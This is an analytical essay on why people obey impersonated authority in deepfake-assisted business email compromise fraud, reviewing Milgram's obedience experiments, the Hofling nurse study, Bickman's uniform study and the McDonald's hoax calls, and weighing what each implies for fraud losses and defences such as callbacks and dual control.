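# Why people obey synthetic authority figures and what that implies for AI persuasion risk

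## What does it mean to obey a synthetic authority figure?

A synthetic authority figure is an AI-generated voice, face, message or persona presented as someone entitled to give the target instructions. Criminals use such figures to pose as chief executives, officials, lawyers and colleagues, usually to get a payment. Well before voice cloning was cheap, fraudsters took tens of millions of dollars from large companies with plain emails in an executive's name, so it isn't obvious how much AI adds. The answer depends on whether people pay because they tend to follow authority, because the fake is good, or because the caller argues well.

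An ordinary scam might begin late on a Friday afternoon, when a clerk in a company's finance department gets an email that appears to come from the chief executive. It says the company is about to buy a firm abroad, the lawyers need a deposit of $120,000 before the banks close, and nobody else may hear of it until the announcement. A few minutes later, a voice that sounds like the chief executive's asks over the phone whether the money has gone. The clerk sends it. Little of this is new apart from the voice. The FBI's *Business E-mail Compromise*, a public warning, describes fake lawyers who press for speed or secrecy and sometimes time the request for the end of the working day or week.

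Everyday speech doesn't always distinguish deception, compliance, obedience and persuasion, all of which may have played a part in this clerk's case. Deception is causing a false belief, and the fraudster deceived her about who was making the request. She also complied, meaning that she did what someone asked, for whatever reason, without necessarily changing her mind about whether it was right or wise. Obedience is the narrower case of doing something because a person with recognised authority ordered it, so if the clerk would have sent the money at any colleague's polite request, she complied without obeying. Persuasion is changing someone's attitude or decision through arguments, information or appeals. The clerk was persuaded if she hesitated and then agreed because the caller explained the timetable of the deal.

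This kind of fraud is called business email compromise (BEC). A criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier, often from a hijacked or lookalike account, to obtain a payment or data. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* already describes the use of borrowed authority to make people act quickly or secretly. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 BEC complaints for 2025 and losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. The voice on the phone is a deepfake, meaning AI-generated audio or video that imitates a real person. An audio deepfake is called a voice clone.

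Two procedures might have saved the money. In a callback, the clerk confirms the request by contacting the chief executive on a number or channel she obtained independently of the request. Under dual control, one person prepares a payment and another must approve it before release.

### Why an order is worth forging

Philosophers define obedience more strictly than most writing on fraud does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes Robert Paul Wolff's view that to obey is to do what someone says "because he tells you to do it". Most theorists add that a legitimate order gives a content-independent reason to act, meaning one that comes from who issued the order, whatever the order is. This makes orders attractive to forge, because a fraudster mostly needs the order to appear to come from the right source, rather than a good argument for following it.

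The same entry distinguishes practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives them reasons to believe. An impostor who poses as a boss and demands a transfer is claiming practical authority. If the impostor instead poses as the bank's fraud team and explains that an account is in danger, the claim is to theoretical authority, and the victim then moves the money on her own judgement. Both impostors use authority cues (signs of rank or office, such as a title, a caller name or a familiar voice), but only the fake boss asks for obedience in the strict sense.

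On Joseph Raz's account of authority, which the entry sets out, an order displaces only some of the subordinate's own reasons. A manager's instruction may override an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but it may not override the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. A company can apply this by making a rule that no executive, however senior, may waive the second approval on a payment. An order from the chief executive is then no longer a reason to skip that approval, even if the order is genuine.

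### The chain from attempt to loss

Every impersonation involves a false belief about identity. Asking whether the clerk was deceived or obedient therefore gets nowhere, since she obeyed the person she wrongly believed she was hearing. It is more useful to ask which link in the chain limits the fraudster's success. The chain can be written as a product:

Expected loss = attempts × chance the target accepts the claimed identity × chance the target acts, given acceptance × chance no control stops the payment × amount × share not recovered

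"Amount" here is the average size of the payments that get through.

| Term | What moves it |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The cost and speed of producing fakes, including with AI |
| Acceptance of the identity | Realism; authority cues; how well the target knows the real person |
| Action, given acceptance | Authority; urgency; persuasion; how free the target feels to refuse |
| No control stops the payment | Callbacks, dual control and payee name checks, in which a bank compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account |
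| Amount | Payment limits; what the pretext can plausibly justify |
| Share not recovered | How fast the victim reports the fraud and the bank freezes the money |

How much more harm better deepfakes do depends heavily on how well the crude ones already work, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a gang makes 1,000 attempts, 30% of targets accept the fake identity, 20% of those act, and controls miss half of the resulting payments. Thirty payments get through. If the average payment is $100,000 and victims never recover 80% of the money, the expected loss is $2.4 million. A better fake that raises acceptance from 30% to 60% doubles the loss. But if the crude fake already convinced 90% of targets, even a perfect one could increase the loss by only about 11%.

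Real figures are scarce for some terms, but recovery is among the better documented. In 2025 the FBI tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and succeeded for $679 million, or 58%. That would put the unrecovered share at 42%, which is probably a lower bound for BEC as a whole because the figure covers several kinds of fraud, includes only cases that reached the FBI's recovery team, and counts money frozen rather than money returned. Recovery was far worse in an older set of cases, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined nine listed companies hit by BEC. The Journal of Accountancy's *After investigation, SEC issues cyberfraud alert* (2018) puts their combined loss at nearly $100 million, almost none of it recovered.

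The middle terms are harder to determine, partly because authority affects more than one term. It makes a target more willing to act. It can also raise acceptance, since a clerk may not dare to question a chief executive's identity, and it can weaken controls if the supposed chief executive tells the second approver to hurry up. Realism mainly affects acceptance, though a good enough fake may also fool the approver. Persuasion mainly affects action, and the recent finding that AI can out-persuade expert humans matters for fraud to the extent that this term can still increase.

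The formula also leaves something out. It assumes that only people who accept the identity will pay, and some may pay while they still have doubts. Write *a* for the chance of acceptance, *c* for the chance of acting given acceptance, and *d* for the chance of acting given doubt. Then:

Chance of acting = *a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *d*

If *c* and *d* stay fixed, raising acceptance raises the chance of acting by the increase in acceptance times (*c* − *d*). With the invented figures above and *d* at zero, doubling acceptance from 30% to 60% doubles the share of targets who act, from 6% to 12%. If one doubter in ten acts anyway, the same increase in acceptance raises the share only from 13% to 16%. If doubters act as often as believers, making the fake more realistic has no effect on the share who act.

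### Two readings of the same fraud

On the compliance reading, impersonation fraud succeeds mainly because people follow apparent authority, so a crude fake is often enough. *FBI Crime Report Lists Business Email Compromise as Top Scam* (Rash, 2019) gives an early version of this reading, describing the scam as aimed at organisations that depend on employees' "unquestioning obedience" to supervisors. The psychological background is Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which many people followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were painful electric shocks.

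The SEC's cases illustrate this view. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the emails from fake executives often contained spelling and grammatical errors and gave few details about the supposed deal. They demanded secrecy and completion within days. Most of the companies would not normally have made foreign transactions of that type, and the recipients were usually midlevel staff who had no part in such deals. The SEC considered the frauds unsophisticated in design and technology, but each of the nine companies lost at least $1 million.

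These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, however. The SEC selected companies that had lost money, so the cases don't show how many others received the same clumsy emails and deleted them. The recipients also rarely dealt with the executives being impersonated. Someone who doesn't know how the chief executive writes has little to compare an email with and may fully believe a bad forgery.

If the deception reading is right, the fraud succeeds mainly because the fake is convincing, so better fakes mean more losses. The FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024) tends toward this reading. It warns that AI makes schemes more believable and corrects human errors that might reveal them, and it lists live video chats with fake executives as one way criminals use AI. The argument is reasonable. If some staff used to catch fraudsters by their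 bad grammar, they will catch fewer once the grammar is good, whatever their attitude to authority.

How much better fakes could add to losses depends on how often people already accept current ones. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. If acceptance on fraudulent calls were that high, a flawless clone could raise losses through this term by at most a quarter. Acceptance may well be lower, because a caller also has to hold a conversation and know things about the company.

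In *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, Ashraf (2026) accepts that fakes are now convincing and concludes that defenders should concentrate on protecting the victim's decision rather than on detection. The paper's main idea is "decision compression", in which the attacker reduces the time and the channels a victim has for checking. Its leading example is the 2024 fraud on the engineering firm Arup. Ashraf argues that interrupting a video meeting to verify the participants would have seemed unprofessional. If that is right, deference helped to sustain the false belief, and the two readings are less separate in practice than in theory.

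Some BEC doesn't fit the compliance reading well. In the SEC's other group of cases, criminals hacked suppliers' email accounts, asked for a change of bank details and attached doctored invoices. Staff then paid bills the company really owed into the wrong account, without an order from anyone senior. These frauds were more technically sophisticated than those in the first group, and they worked by looking like routine business.

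### Observations that would separate the readings

The most direct test would be to randomly assign similar employees to receive either a crude or a polished version of the same request. If the crude version gets nearly as many payments, better fakes matter little. That alone wouldn't show that employees paid because of the sender's authority, since the crude version might have been believable enough. The experimenter would also have to vary the claimed sender's rank and record whether employees believed the sender was genuine.

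Belief also matters because a clerk who thinks "this is probably not the boss" and pays anyway is strong evidence for the compliance reading. The *d* in the equation above stands for such people, who are hard to count. Victims who say afterwards that something felt wrong may have come to think so only after learning they were deceived, and a researcher who asks during the call whether it seems genuine suggests to the clerk that it might not be.

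A third kind of evidence would come from changing what people feel allowed to do. Suppose a company tells half of its finance staff that nobody will be criticized for refusing or delaying a payment, but tells them nothing about how to spot a fake. If those staff pay fewer fraudulent requests but are no better at telling real requests from fake ones, the permission has reduced their obedience. If they also get better at spotting fakes, the result is ambiguous, because people who feel free to refuse may look more carefully.

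Studies of whether people can recognise synthetic speech can't by themselves show whether people would obey it. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), for instance, participants hear identical scam scripts in human and AI-generated voices, classify each voice and report how confident they are. The study doesn't measure whether they would pay, or even whether they would accept the caller's claimed identity, since a voice they judge to be human could still belong to an impostor.

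A successful callback also doesn't show which reading is correct. When the clerk calls the real chief executive and hears that there is no acquisition, she loses the false belief and no longer has an order to obey, so we would expect her not to pay on either reading. The FBI's advice to hang up and call a number found independently is therefore sound in both cases, but its success would reveal little about why people pay when they don't call.

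### Borrowed authority and the machine's own

"Obeying an AI" can mean two different things. The clerk who followed an order from software posing as a chief executive thought she was obeying the executive, and she probably would not have complied had she known the truth. A delivery driver who follows a dispatch app's instructions knows that they come from software and follows them anyway. Experiments on whether people follow instructions from a robot or a program resemble the driver's case, so they bear on fraud only indirectly.

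Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, make a similar distinction within legitimate management. They ran six workshops in which 23 managers and workers invented stories about "manager clones", AI agents that imitate a particular manager's style and act in that manager's place. Earlier research on algorithmic bosses found that workers judge them by whether their procedures are fair, transparent and predictable. The workshop participants instead judged a clone by whether it seemed an authentic extension of the manager, and worried that it would give answers the real manager never would. Because the situations were imagined, the study shows how people talk about such authority, not how they would act under it.

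Authorised clones would complicate the clerk's position. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman have already released AI avatars of themselves. Where a chief executive's clone routinely passes on instructions, an employee who correctly recognises a synthetic voice has learned almost nothing about whether the chief executive authorised the requested payment, and she still has to check.

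## Why do people obey authority in laboratory experiments?

Laboratory experiments on obedience mostly provide evidence about *c*, the chance that someone acts once she accepts that the authority is genuine. In the best-known experiments, run by the psychologist Stanley Milgram at Yale University in 1961 and 1962, participants met the man who gave the orders and had little reason to doubt that he was in charge. He was a biology teacher playing a scientist, but he had Milgram's permission to give the orders. We therefore can't use the results to judge how easily people accept a false identity, but they are more useful for judging how much an order increases the chance that someone acts and what weakens that effect.

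### The baseline experiment

For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram recruited 40 men for what they believed was a study of memory. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The teacher watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and attach an electrode to his wrist. The teacher then sat at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts. He tested the learner on word pairs and was told to give a shock for each wrong answer, one step stronger each time. The learner received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

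If the teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four standard replies, or prods, in order. The mildest was "Please continue". The next two appealed to what the experiment required, and the last was "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused, the session ended. Refusing cost him no money, since the experimenter had already told him he would keep the $4.50 fee whatever happened.

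Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) gave every shock, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1% would go to the end. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered as they went on. Milgram's book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) reports a harsher baseline, in which the learner mentions a heart condition, screams and demands to be let out. Again, 26 of 40 participants went to the end.

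Milgram also tested whether the orders were causing people to give the shocks. He let another 40 people choose the shock level themselves, and 38 of them never went beyond the point where the learner first protested vehemently. This suggests that hardly anyone wanted to hurt the learner.

### Orders from a distance, from nobodies and from rivals

Milgram later varied the situation in more than twenty ways. The table shows the variations closest to impersonation fraud. The counts come from his book and from Haslam, Loughnan and Perry's *Meta-Milgram* (2014), which pools 21 of his conditions.

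| Condition | Gave every shock |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with the experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (38%) |
| Invented firm in a rundown office building | 19 of 40 (48%) |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Fellow participant suggests the shock levels | 4 of 20 (20%) |
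| Experimenter puts a fellow participant in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 (93%) |

People obeyed far less when the orders came from a distance. Only about a third as many went to the end when the experimenter gave orders by telephone as when he sat a few feet away. Across the telephone and recorded-instruction conditions, in which the experimenter was absent, 24 of 80 people (30%) went to the end. Some people falsely assured him over the telephone that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. Milgram found that if the experimenter came back into the room after someone had refused by telephone, he could often get that person to continue.

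We shouldn't expect the 30% figure to carry over to an office, even though a fraudster on the phone seems to be in the same weak position as that absent experimenter. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) says that obedience typically involves a demand that the person sees as immoral and a conflict over whether to carry it out. A clerk who is asked to pay a deposit may feel no conflict, because paying deposits is her job. That should make her more compliant than Milgram's participants, but field studies of nurses who took telephone orders from an unfamiliar doctor have found both very high and very low rates of compliance.

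The institution's prestige mattered little. Milgram moved the experiment to sparsely furnished rooms in Bridgeport, a nearby industrial city, and ran it under the name of a fictitious research firm. Nineteen of 40 people still went to the end, which was not significantly fewer than at Yale. Changing the actors at Yale had already lowered the number to 20. One man in Bridgeport later wrote that he had wondered whether the researchers were "legit" and thought the participants had been "dopes" not to check. Milgram suggested that people respond more to an institution's category than to its standing, much as they deposit money in seedy-looking banks. If so, people may obey a fake law firm even if it doesn't look prestigious.

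Open disagreement, however, sharply reduced obedience. When one experimenter said to stop and another said to go on, 4 of 20 participants went to the end. (This counts only the second part of the session, because the first ended at 150 volts.) When two other "teachers", both actors, refused to continue, only 4 of 40 real participants carried on without them. Haslam and Perry (2014) point out that Milgram's participants were otherwise alone, without the allies people can usually find when someone is pressing them to obey. Milgram's article also lists the lack of any chance to talk the situation over and the shortage of time to think among the likely causes of obedience. Fraudsters who demand secrecy and speed deliberately create both conditions.

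People also obeyed less often when the order came from someone without rank. When the experimenter left the room and an apparent fellow participant proposed raising the shocks, 4 of 20 people continued to the highest level. When the experimenter first put that participant in charge of the shock levels, 11 of 20 did. The samples are tiny, and the two conditions differed in how explicit the instruction was as well as in rank. Still, the second condition resembles a common form of business email compromise, in which a scammer posing as the chief executive tells a clerk to take instructions from a lawyer she has never met.

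Obedience was highest in the table when participants only read out the words and someone else pressed the switches: 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Dual control, in which two employees share the handling of a payment, could similarly leave each feeling that the other is responsible, so it matters what the second person actually has to check.

### How solid the pattern is

Comparisons between groups of 20 or 40 people are shaky, which is the reason for pooling them. Haslam and colleagues combined the results of 740 participants, of whom 43.6% obeyed fully. They then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each feature of the situation changes the odds of obeying while it holds the other features fixed. Distance from the experimenter had a coefficient of −1.14, which multiplies the odds by e^(−1.14), or about 0.32. For a group that would otherwise obey at the baseline rate of 65%:

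Odds before = 0.65 / 0.35 ≈ 1.86

Odds after = 1.86 × 0.32 ≈ 0.59

Chance of obeying = 0.59 / 1.59 ≈ 37%

Pressure from peers who refused had a stronger effect, cutting the odds to about a twelfth. The site made no reliable difference. Explicit orders to raise the shocks had the biggest effect. In conditions with such orders, 49% of participants went to the end, compared with 12% in conditions without them. I trust the direction of the distance effect more than its size, because the analysis treats four conditions as distant, and in two of them a fellow participant took over the experimenter's role.

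Ethics rules now prevent a full repeat of Milgram's experiment. In 2009, Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past that point had continued to 450. The Psychologist reports that 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's. If 79% of those willing participants had continued to 450 volts, full obedience would have been about 55%. Burger also had some participants first watch another person refuse. This made no reliable difference, whereas seeing two people refuse had reduced obedience in Milgram's research, so a single dissenter may not be enough to reduce it.

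Polish researchers have found even higher rates, though over the same shortened range. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram's Experiment Today?* mentions a 2015 replication by Dariusz Dolinski and colleagues in which obedience exceeded Milgram's, at lower shock levels. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) report that 36 of 40 people in the standard arrangement pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. When participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables, 31 of 40 did so, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 2024 experiment, Dolinski and Grzyb varied who sat in the room with the participant, with 40 people in each of four arrangements. The experimenter's presence raised obedience and the learner's presence lowered it, as in Milgram's own experiments. Other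 experimenters have varied the authority itself, including by replacing it with a robot.

### Three explanations

Milgram attributed obedience to an "agentic state". He thought people in a hierarchy can come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do. One man in the baseline experiment, who kept objecting that the learner was "hollering", asked who would take responsibility. The experimenter said he would, and the man went on to 450 volts. More recent evidence comes from studies of the sense of agency, the feeling of having caused something. People tend to judge the gap between an action and its result as shorter when they feel they caused the result. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (2024) found that people acting under orders perceived longer gaps than people who chose freely,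 which suggests that orders weaken the sense of agency. The method doesn't test whether a weaker sense of agency makes people obey.

This explanation fits the finding that few people obeyed a fellow participant, who had no authority and so couldn't take responsibility from them. It also fits the effect of experimenters disagreeing, since a person can hardly be the instrument of two opposite wishes. The telephone result is harder to explain, because the experimenter's rank didn't change when he left the room. A person who secretly presses the lowest switch while claiming to raise the shocks also doesn't seem to have handed over control of his actions. Grzyb and Dolinski report that, after the experiment, obedient participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. The two psychologists still defend the agentic state, reasonably objecting that people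 who have just hurt someone may blame themselves in a way they didn't at the time.

The social psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who led the pooled analysis) and Stephen Reicher propose engaged followership, in which people help an authority because they identify with it and share its goal. In *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that people who do harm for an authority may believe they are doing good, rather than just conforming blindly. On this view, Milgram's participants thought they were helping science. Haslam, Reicher and a colleague asked raters how far participants in 15 of Milgram's conditions would identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience was higher in the conditions where the raters expected more identification with the experimenter.

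Grzyb and Dolinski reply that expert raters expected participants in the harsher baseline to identify more with the learner, yet obedience there was among the highest. A correlation across 15 conditions can survive one exception, but other results also count against the theory. In a separate 2025 experiment, Grzyb and colleagues described the study as a purely commercial marketing test, and people obeyed just as much as when it was for science. The small difference between Yale and Bridgeport is consistent with that result. In *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms*, by Le and Caspar (2026), participants received orders to give a victim real, mildly painful shocks. Those who identified strongly with the experimenter refused no less often than those who identified weakly. Le and Caspar measured identification rather than manipulating it, so they could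 have missed an effect, but their result still counts against a theory that explains obedience by identification.

The remaining explanation is fear of open confrontation. In his book, Milgram lists politeness and the awkwardness of withdrawing among the factors that keep people in the experiment. A participant may want to stop but can't bring himself to accuse the experimenter of wrongdoing to his face. In a 2024 analysis that Grzyb and Dolinski cite, Künstler divided Milgram's conditions by whether stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter. On average, 54.61% of participants finished when it did, compared with 11.25% when it didn't. Künstler sorted the conditions after their results were known, so the gap probably overstates the support for the theory somewhat.

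Of the three, I think this one fits the variations best. It accounts for the telephone result and especially for the lies, which let people spare the learner without an argument. Stopping is also much less awkward when peers refuse first or a second experimenter says to stop. But this can't explain all of the obedience, since 30% obeyed an experimenter who wasn't there. One participant in the telephone condition, whom Milgram calls Mr. Gino, went to 450 volts alone in the room, believing that the learner might be dead. He said that Yale knew what was going on and that "they know more than I do". He was deferring to Yale's supposed knowledge, which is closer to theoretical authority than to following orders.

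### Why the bluntest order failed

According to Grzyb and Dolinski's summary of the evidence, the milder prods generally worked, but the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on", always led to refusal. Supporters of engaged followership take this as evidence against the agentic state, because people went along with appeals to the experiment's needs but rebelled when given a direct order. If people simply followed orders, the fourth prod should have been the most effective.

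The obvious problem with that inference is that only participants who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth, and they were the most likely to refuse anyway. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney addressed this in 2014 with an online experiment in which each participant received only one kind of prod, and the direct order was again the least effective. The task, however, was to choose unpleasant words to describe groups of people, and Grzyb and Dolinski dismiss it as unrelated to Milgram's situation because nobody suffered and no authority was really applying pressure.

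Their own explanation is that the fourth prod broke the experimenter's promise that participants could withdraw at any time. This fits the modern replications, which repeat the promise several times. It fits the original less well, because the assurance that Milgram's article quotes concerns only the fee. A simpler possibility is that telling people they have no choice reminds them that they do. Whatever the reason, a fake executive who gives direct orders may get less compliance than one who politely explains what the company needs.

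### Did they believe it, and did they follow instructions?

All three explanations assume that participants thought they were hurting someone. Milgram reported that 80.1% of them later said they fully or probably believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed an unpublished comparison by Milgram's assistant of the shocks given by believers and doubters. In 18 of 23 conditions, participants who fully believed gave weaker shocks on average than those who didn't. So some of the apparent obedience came from people who suspected that nobody was getting hurt.

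Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, argues that participants who doubted the shocks were real couldn't be sure. The learner was behind a wall and sounded as if he was in agony, so anyone who continued on the suspicion that the shocks were fake was still risking another person's life. One sceptical participant refused for this reason, saying, "I can't take that chance". I think Russell is right that the doubters' behaviour is still worth explaining, although taking a small risk for an experimenter is much less disturbing than electrocuting someone for him.

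This is only partly comparable to fraud, because Milgram's doubters questioned whether the harm was real, while an employee who suspects a deepfake questions whether the authority is real. The doubters' behaviour therefore gives no estimate of *d*, the chance that someone acts while doubting the caller's identity. It does show that people can have serious doubts about a situation and still go along with it.

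The recordings also show that obedient participants often failed to follow the experiment's instructions. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which David Kaposi and David Sumeghy coded 136 recordings from four conditions. Each shock required five steps: reading the question, judging the answer, announcing the voltage, pressing the lever and reading out the correct answer. Participants who went to the end skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of these sequences, and none followed the procedure throughout. For those who eventually refused, the figure was 30.6% before they stopped. Obedient participants' most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, which made it impossible for him to answer.

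Timing may explain part of the gap, since violations became much more common as the protests grew louder, and people who quit early missed the loudest ones. Even so, someone who reads questions over a man's screams hardly seems committed to a study of memory, so the finding is another difficulty for engaged followership. Kaposi and Sumeghy argue that the experimenter's silence about the broken rules made the situation coercive. It is unclear from the recordings whether participants were panicking, forgetful or trying to get it over with, but they kept doing the one thing the experimenter visibly cared about. An employee under pressure from a supposed chief executive might likewise make the payment and neglect the paperwork.

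### What each explanation predicts about a fake executive

If the agentic state is the main cause, a fake executive mostly needs to establish rank. Once the clerk accepts him as her superior, she should treat the payment as his decision and care little whether his reasons are good. Saying "I'll take full responsibility for this" should increase the share of clerks who pay. Better voice cloning would help the impostor only by convincing more clerks that he is their boss. The natural defence is to make the clerk personally responsible for verifying requests and to allow no executive to relieve her of that responsibility.

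Engaged followership predicts that the impostor will do better by making the clerk feel like a trusted partner in an important deal, and that bare commands will backfire. It also predicts that loyal employees are at greater risk than resentful ones and that the quality of the story matters a lot, so a more persuasive AI would be a serious problem. A company could respond by persuading staff that checking a request helps the chief executive.

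If people obey because they fear confrontation, the medium should matter. Ignoring an email should be easier than refusing someone on the phone, which should be easier than refusing someone on a video call. Live deepfakes could increase losses even among people who would have believed the email, because they restore some of the pressure that Milgram's experimenter lost when he left the room. Reluctant employees should also stall, invent a problem with the bank's website or hope that someone else blocks the payment. A rule that automatically holds large transfers would let them avoid paying without having to say no to anyone. The SEC's cases don't fit this explanation easily, since companies lost millions to badly written emails with nobody on the line. However, an employee who ignores an email from the chief executive may expect a confrontation the next morning.

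## Do people obey an authority they cannot see or verify?

Obedience fell by about two-thirds when Milgram's experimenter gave his orders by telephone. But in 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues reported that a stranger's telephone call had led almost every nurse they tested to start giving a patient an overdose. The study took place on working hospital wards, and the nurses did not know they were being studied. Cases like this, which needed only a telephone or a costume, give some idea of what impostors could do before AI.

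### Two telephone orders to nurses

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a researcher calling himself Dr Smith, from the psychiatry department, telephoned nurses on night duty who had never met him. He told each nurse to take a drug called Astroten from the medicine cabinet and give a patient 20 mg, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Astroten was a sugar pill, and a hidden observer stopped any nurse who approached the patient with it. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses went to give the dose.

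The hospital didn't allow nurses to take medication orders by telephone, and the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list. Yet only one nurse questioned who Dr Smith was. Almost all the nurses obeyed a caller whose name and voice they didn't know, so even a perfect imitation of a doctor they knew could have persuaded at most one more.

In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they hadn't noticed that the dose was too high, though some may have found it easier to admit missing the label than ignoring it. Any who did miss it never faced the conflict that Milgram's participants felt. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, which is deference to theoretical authority. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. The rule against such orders therefore offered little protection,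 and the same would be true of a payment rule that executives routinely ask staff to skip.

The researchers also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. These were different people, mostly students, with no impatient doctor on the line, so the comparison can't show how much nurses overestimate themselves. Still, a company has little reason to be reassured when employees say they would never pay a fake chief executive. Simply Psychology also describes a 2025 study in which 414 adults predicted that they would be less obedient in Milgram's experiment than other people would. Telling half of them that 65% had obeyed made no significant difference to their predictions about themselves.

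In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried a similar telephone order and got nearly the opposite result. They changed several things at once.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | "Dr Smith", whom nobody knew | Used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which didn't exist | Valium, which the nurses knew well |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Nurses could consult freely |
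| Went to give the overdose | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 18 (11%) |

Chance can't explain a gap this large, even with so few nurses. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 78% to 99% for the first study and from 3% to 33% for the second.

The familiar drug could account for much of the difference. A nurse who knows Valium can recognise a dangerous dose without reading the label, and is less likely to assume the doctor knows something about the drug that she doesn't. That would remove both explanations Hofling's nurses gave. Colleagues could also have made the difference, by spotting the error or by making a nurse feel less alone in refusing. Similarly, Milgram's participants rarely continued after two apparent peers had refused.

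The effect of using a known doctor's name is harder to determine. A known doctor should carry more authority than a stranger, but nurses who know him may find him easier to question or notice that the voice isn't his. A good voice clone would have increased obedience if the nurses refused because of the voice, but would have made little difference if they refused because they knew Valium.

JoVE, a publisher of scientific and teaching videos, credits the drop to nurses' being able to discuss the order with others. The study can't support that conclusion, because no group of nurses could consult colleagues about an unfamiliar drug ordered by an unknown doctor. Separating the effects of the three changes would take eight groups of nurses, one for each combination. Even then, the drop might partly reflect the different hospitals or the 11 years between the two original studies, during which nurses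 may have become more willing to challenge doctors.

Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about the most recent time they had carried out or defied a doctor's order that they felt might harm a patient. According to JoVE, nurses who defied the order reported a stronger sense of personal responsibility. This fits Milgram's idea that obedient people hand responsibility to the authority. But the nurses may have formed these views afterward, since those who defied a doctor have reason to claim the decision as their own, and those who obeyed have reason to blame the doctor.

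### Coins for a guard

Neither telephone study had anyone without authority give the same order, so neither can show how much the title "doctor" added. The psychologist Leonard Bickman made that comparison with uniforms in *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974). An experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped people in the street and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. Vaia's study guide, *Bickman Obedience Study*, gives the number of pedestrians as 153, an average of 17 for each combination of outfit and request.

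People complied more with the guard than with the others. *Respect My Authority!*, by the uniform seller Lead Apparel, reports that 82% picked up the litter for the guard, 64% for the milkman and 36% for the civilian. When the request was for coins, 89% complied with the guard and 33% with the civilian. The behavioural research website Coglode gives the same figures for the coins but wrongly calls the guard a police officer.

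Compared with civilian clothes, the guard's uniform raised compliance by 46 percentage points for the litter and 56 for the coins. A guard has no more right than a milkman to tell passers-by to give their money away, so his authority seems to have extended well beyond his job. About a third of people also did what the civilian asked, so some compliance with a fake executive is probably ordinary helpfulness. The groups were small, and the milkman's intermediate result could be partly due to chance.

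Bickman ran a second experiment to find out why people obeyed the guard. Simply Psychology reports that they obeyed him more than a civilian whether or not he was watching, and Bickman concluded that this was most likely because they saw him as legitimate. In Milgram's experiments, by contrast, obedience depended heavily on whether the authority was in the room. The results may differ because few people mind giving away a dime, whereas many of Milgram's participants badly wanted to stop.

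### The police officer on the line

The most serious evidence comes from a series of crimes committed by phone between 1994 and 2004. A caller posing as a police officer or another authority figure persuaded managers of American restaurants and shops to detain and search employees, usually on the pretext of a theft. More than 70 reports of such calls came from 30 states. In *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn* (2009), the Kentucky Court of Appeals put the number of successful calls to McDonald's restaurants alone at more than thirty.

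That ruling concerns a call to the McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. The caller told an assistant manager, Donna Summers, that an employee had stolen a purse or wallet, and Summers thought his description fitted an 18-year-old who had just finished her shift. He had Summers tell the young woman to choose between being searched in the office and being arrested. The ordeal lasted more than three hours. The caller also had Summers bring in her fiancé, who sexually assaulted the employee on the caller's instructions while Summers was mostly out of the room.

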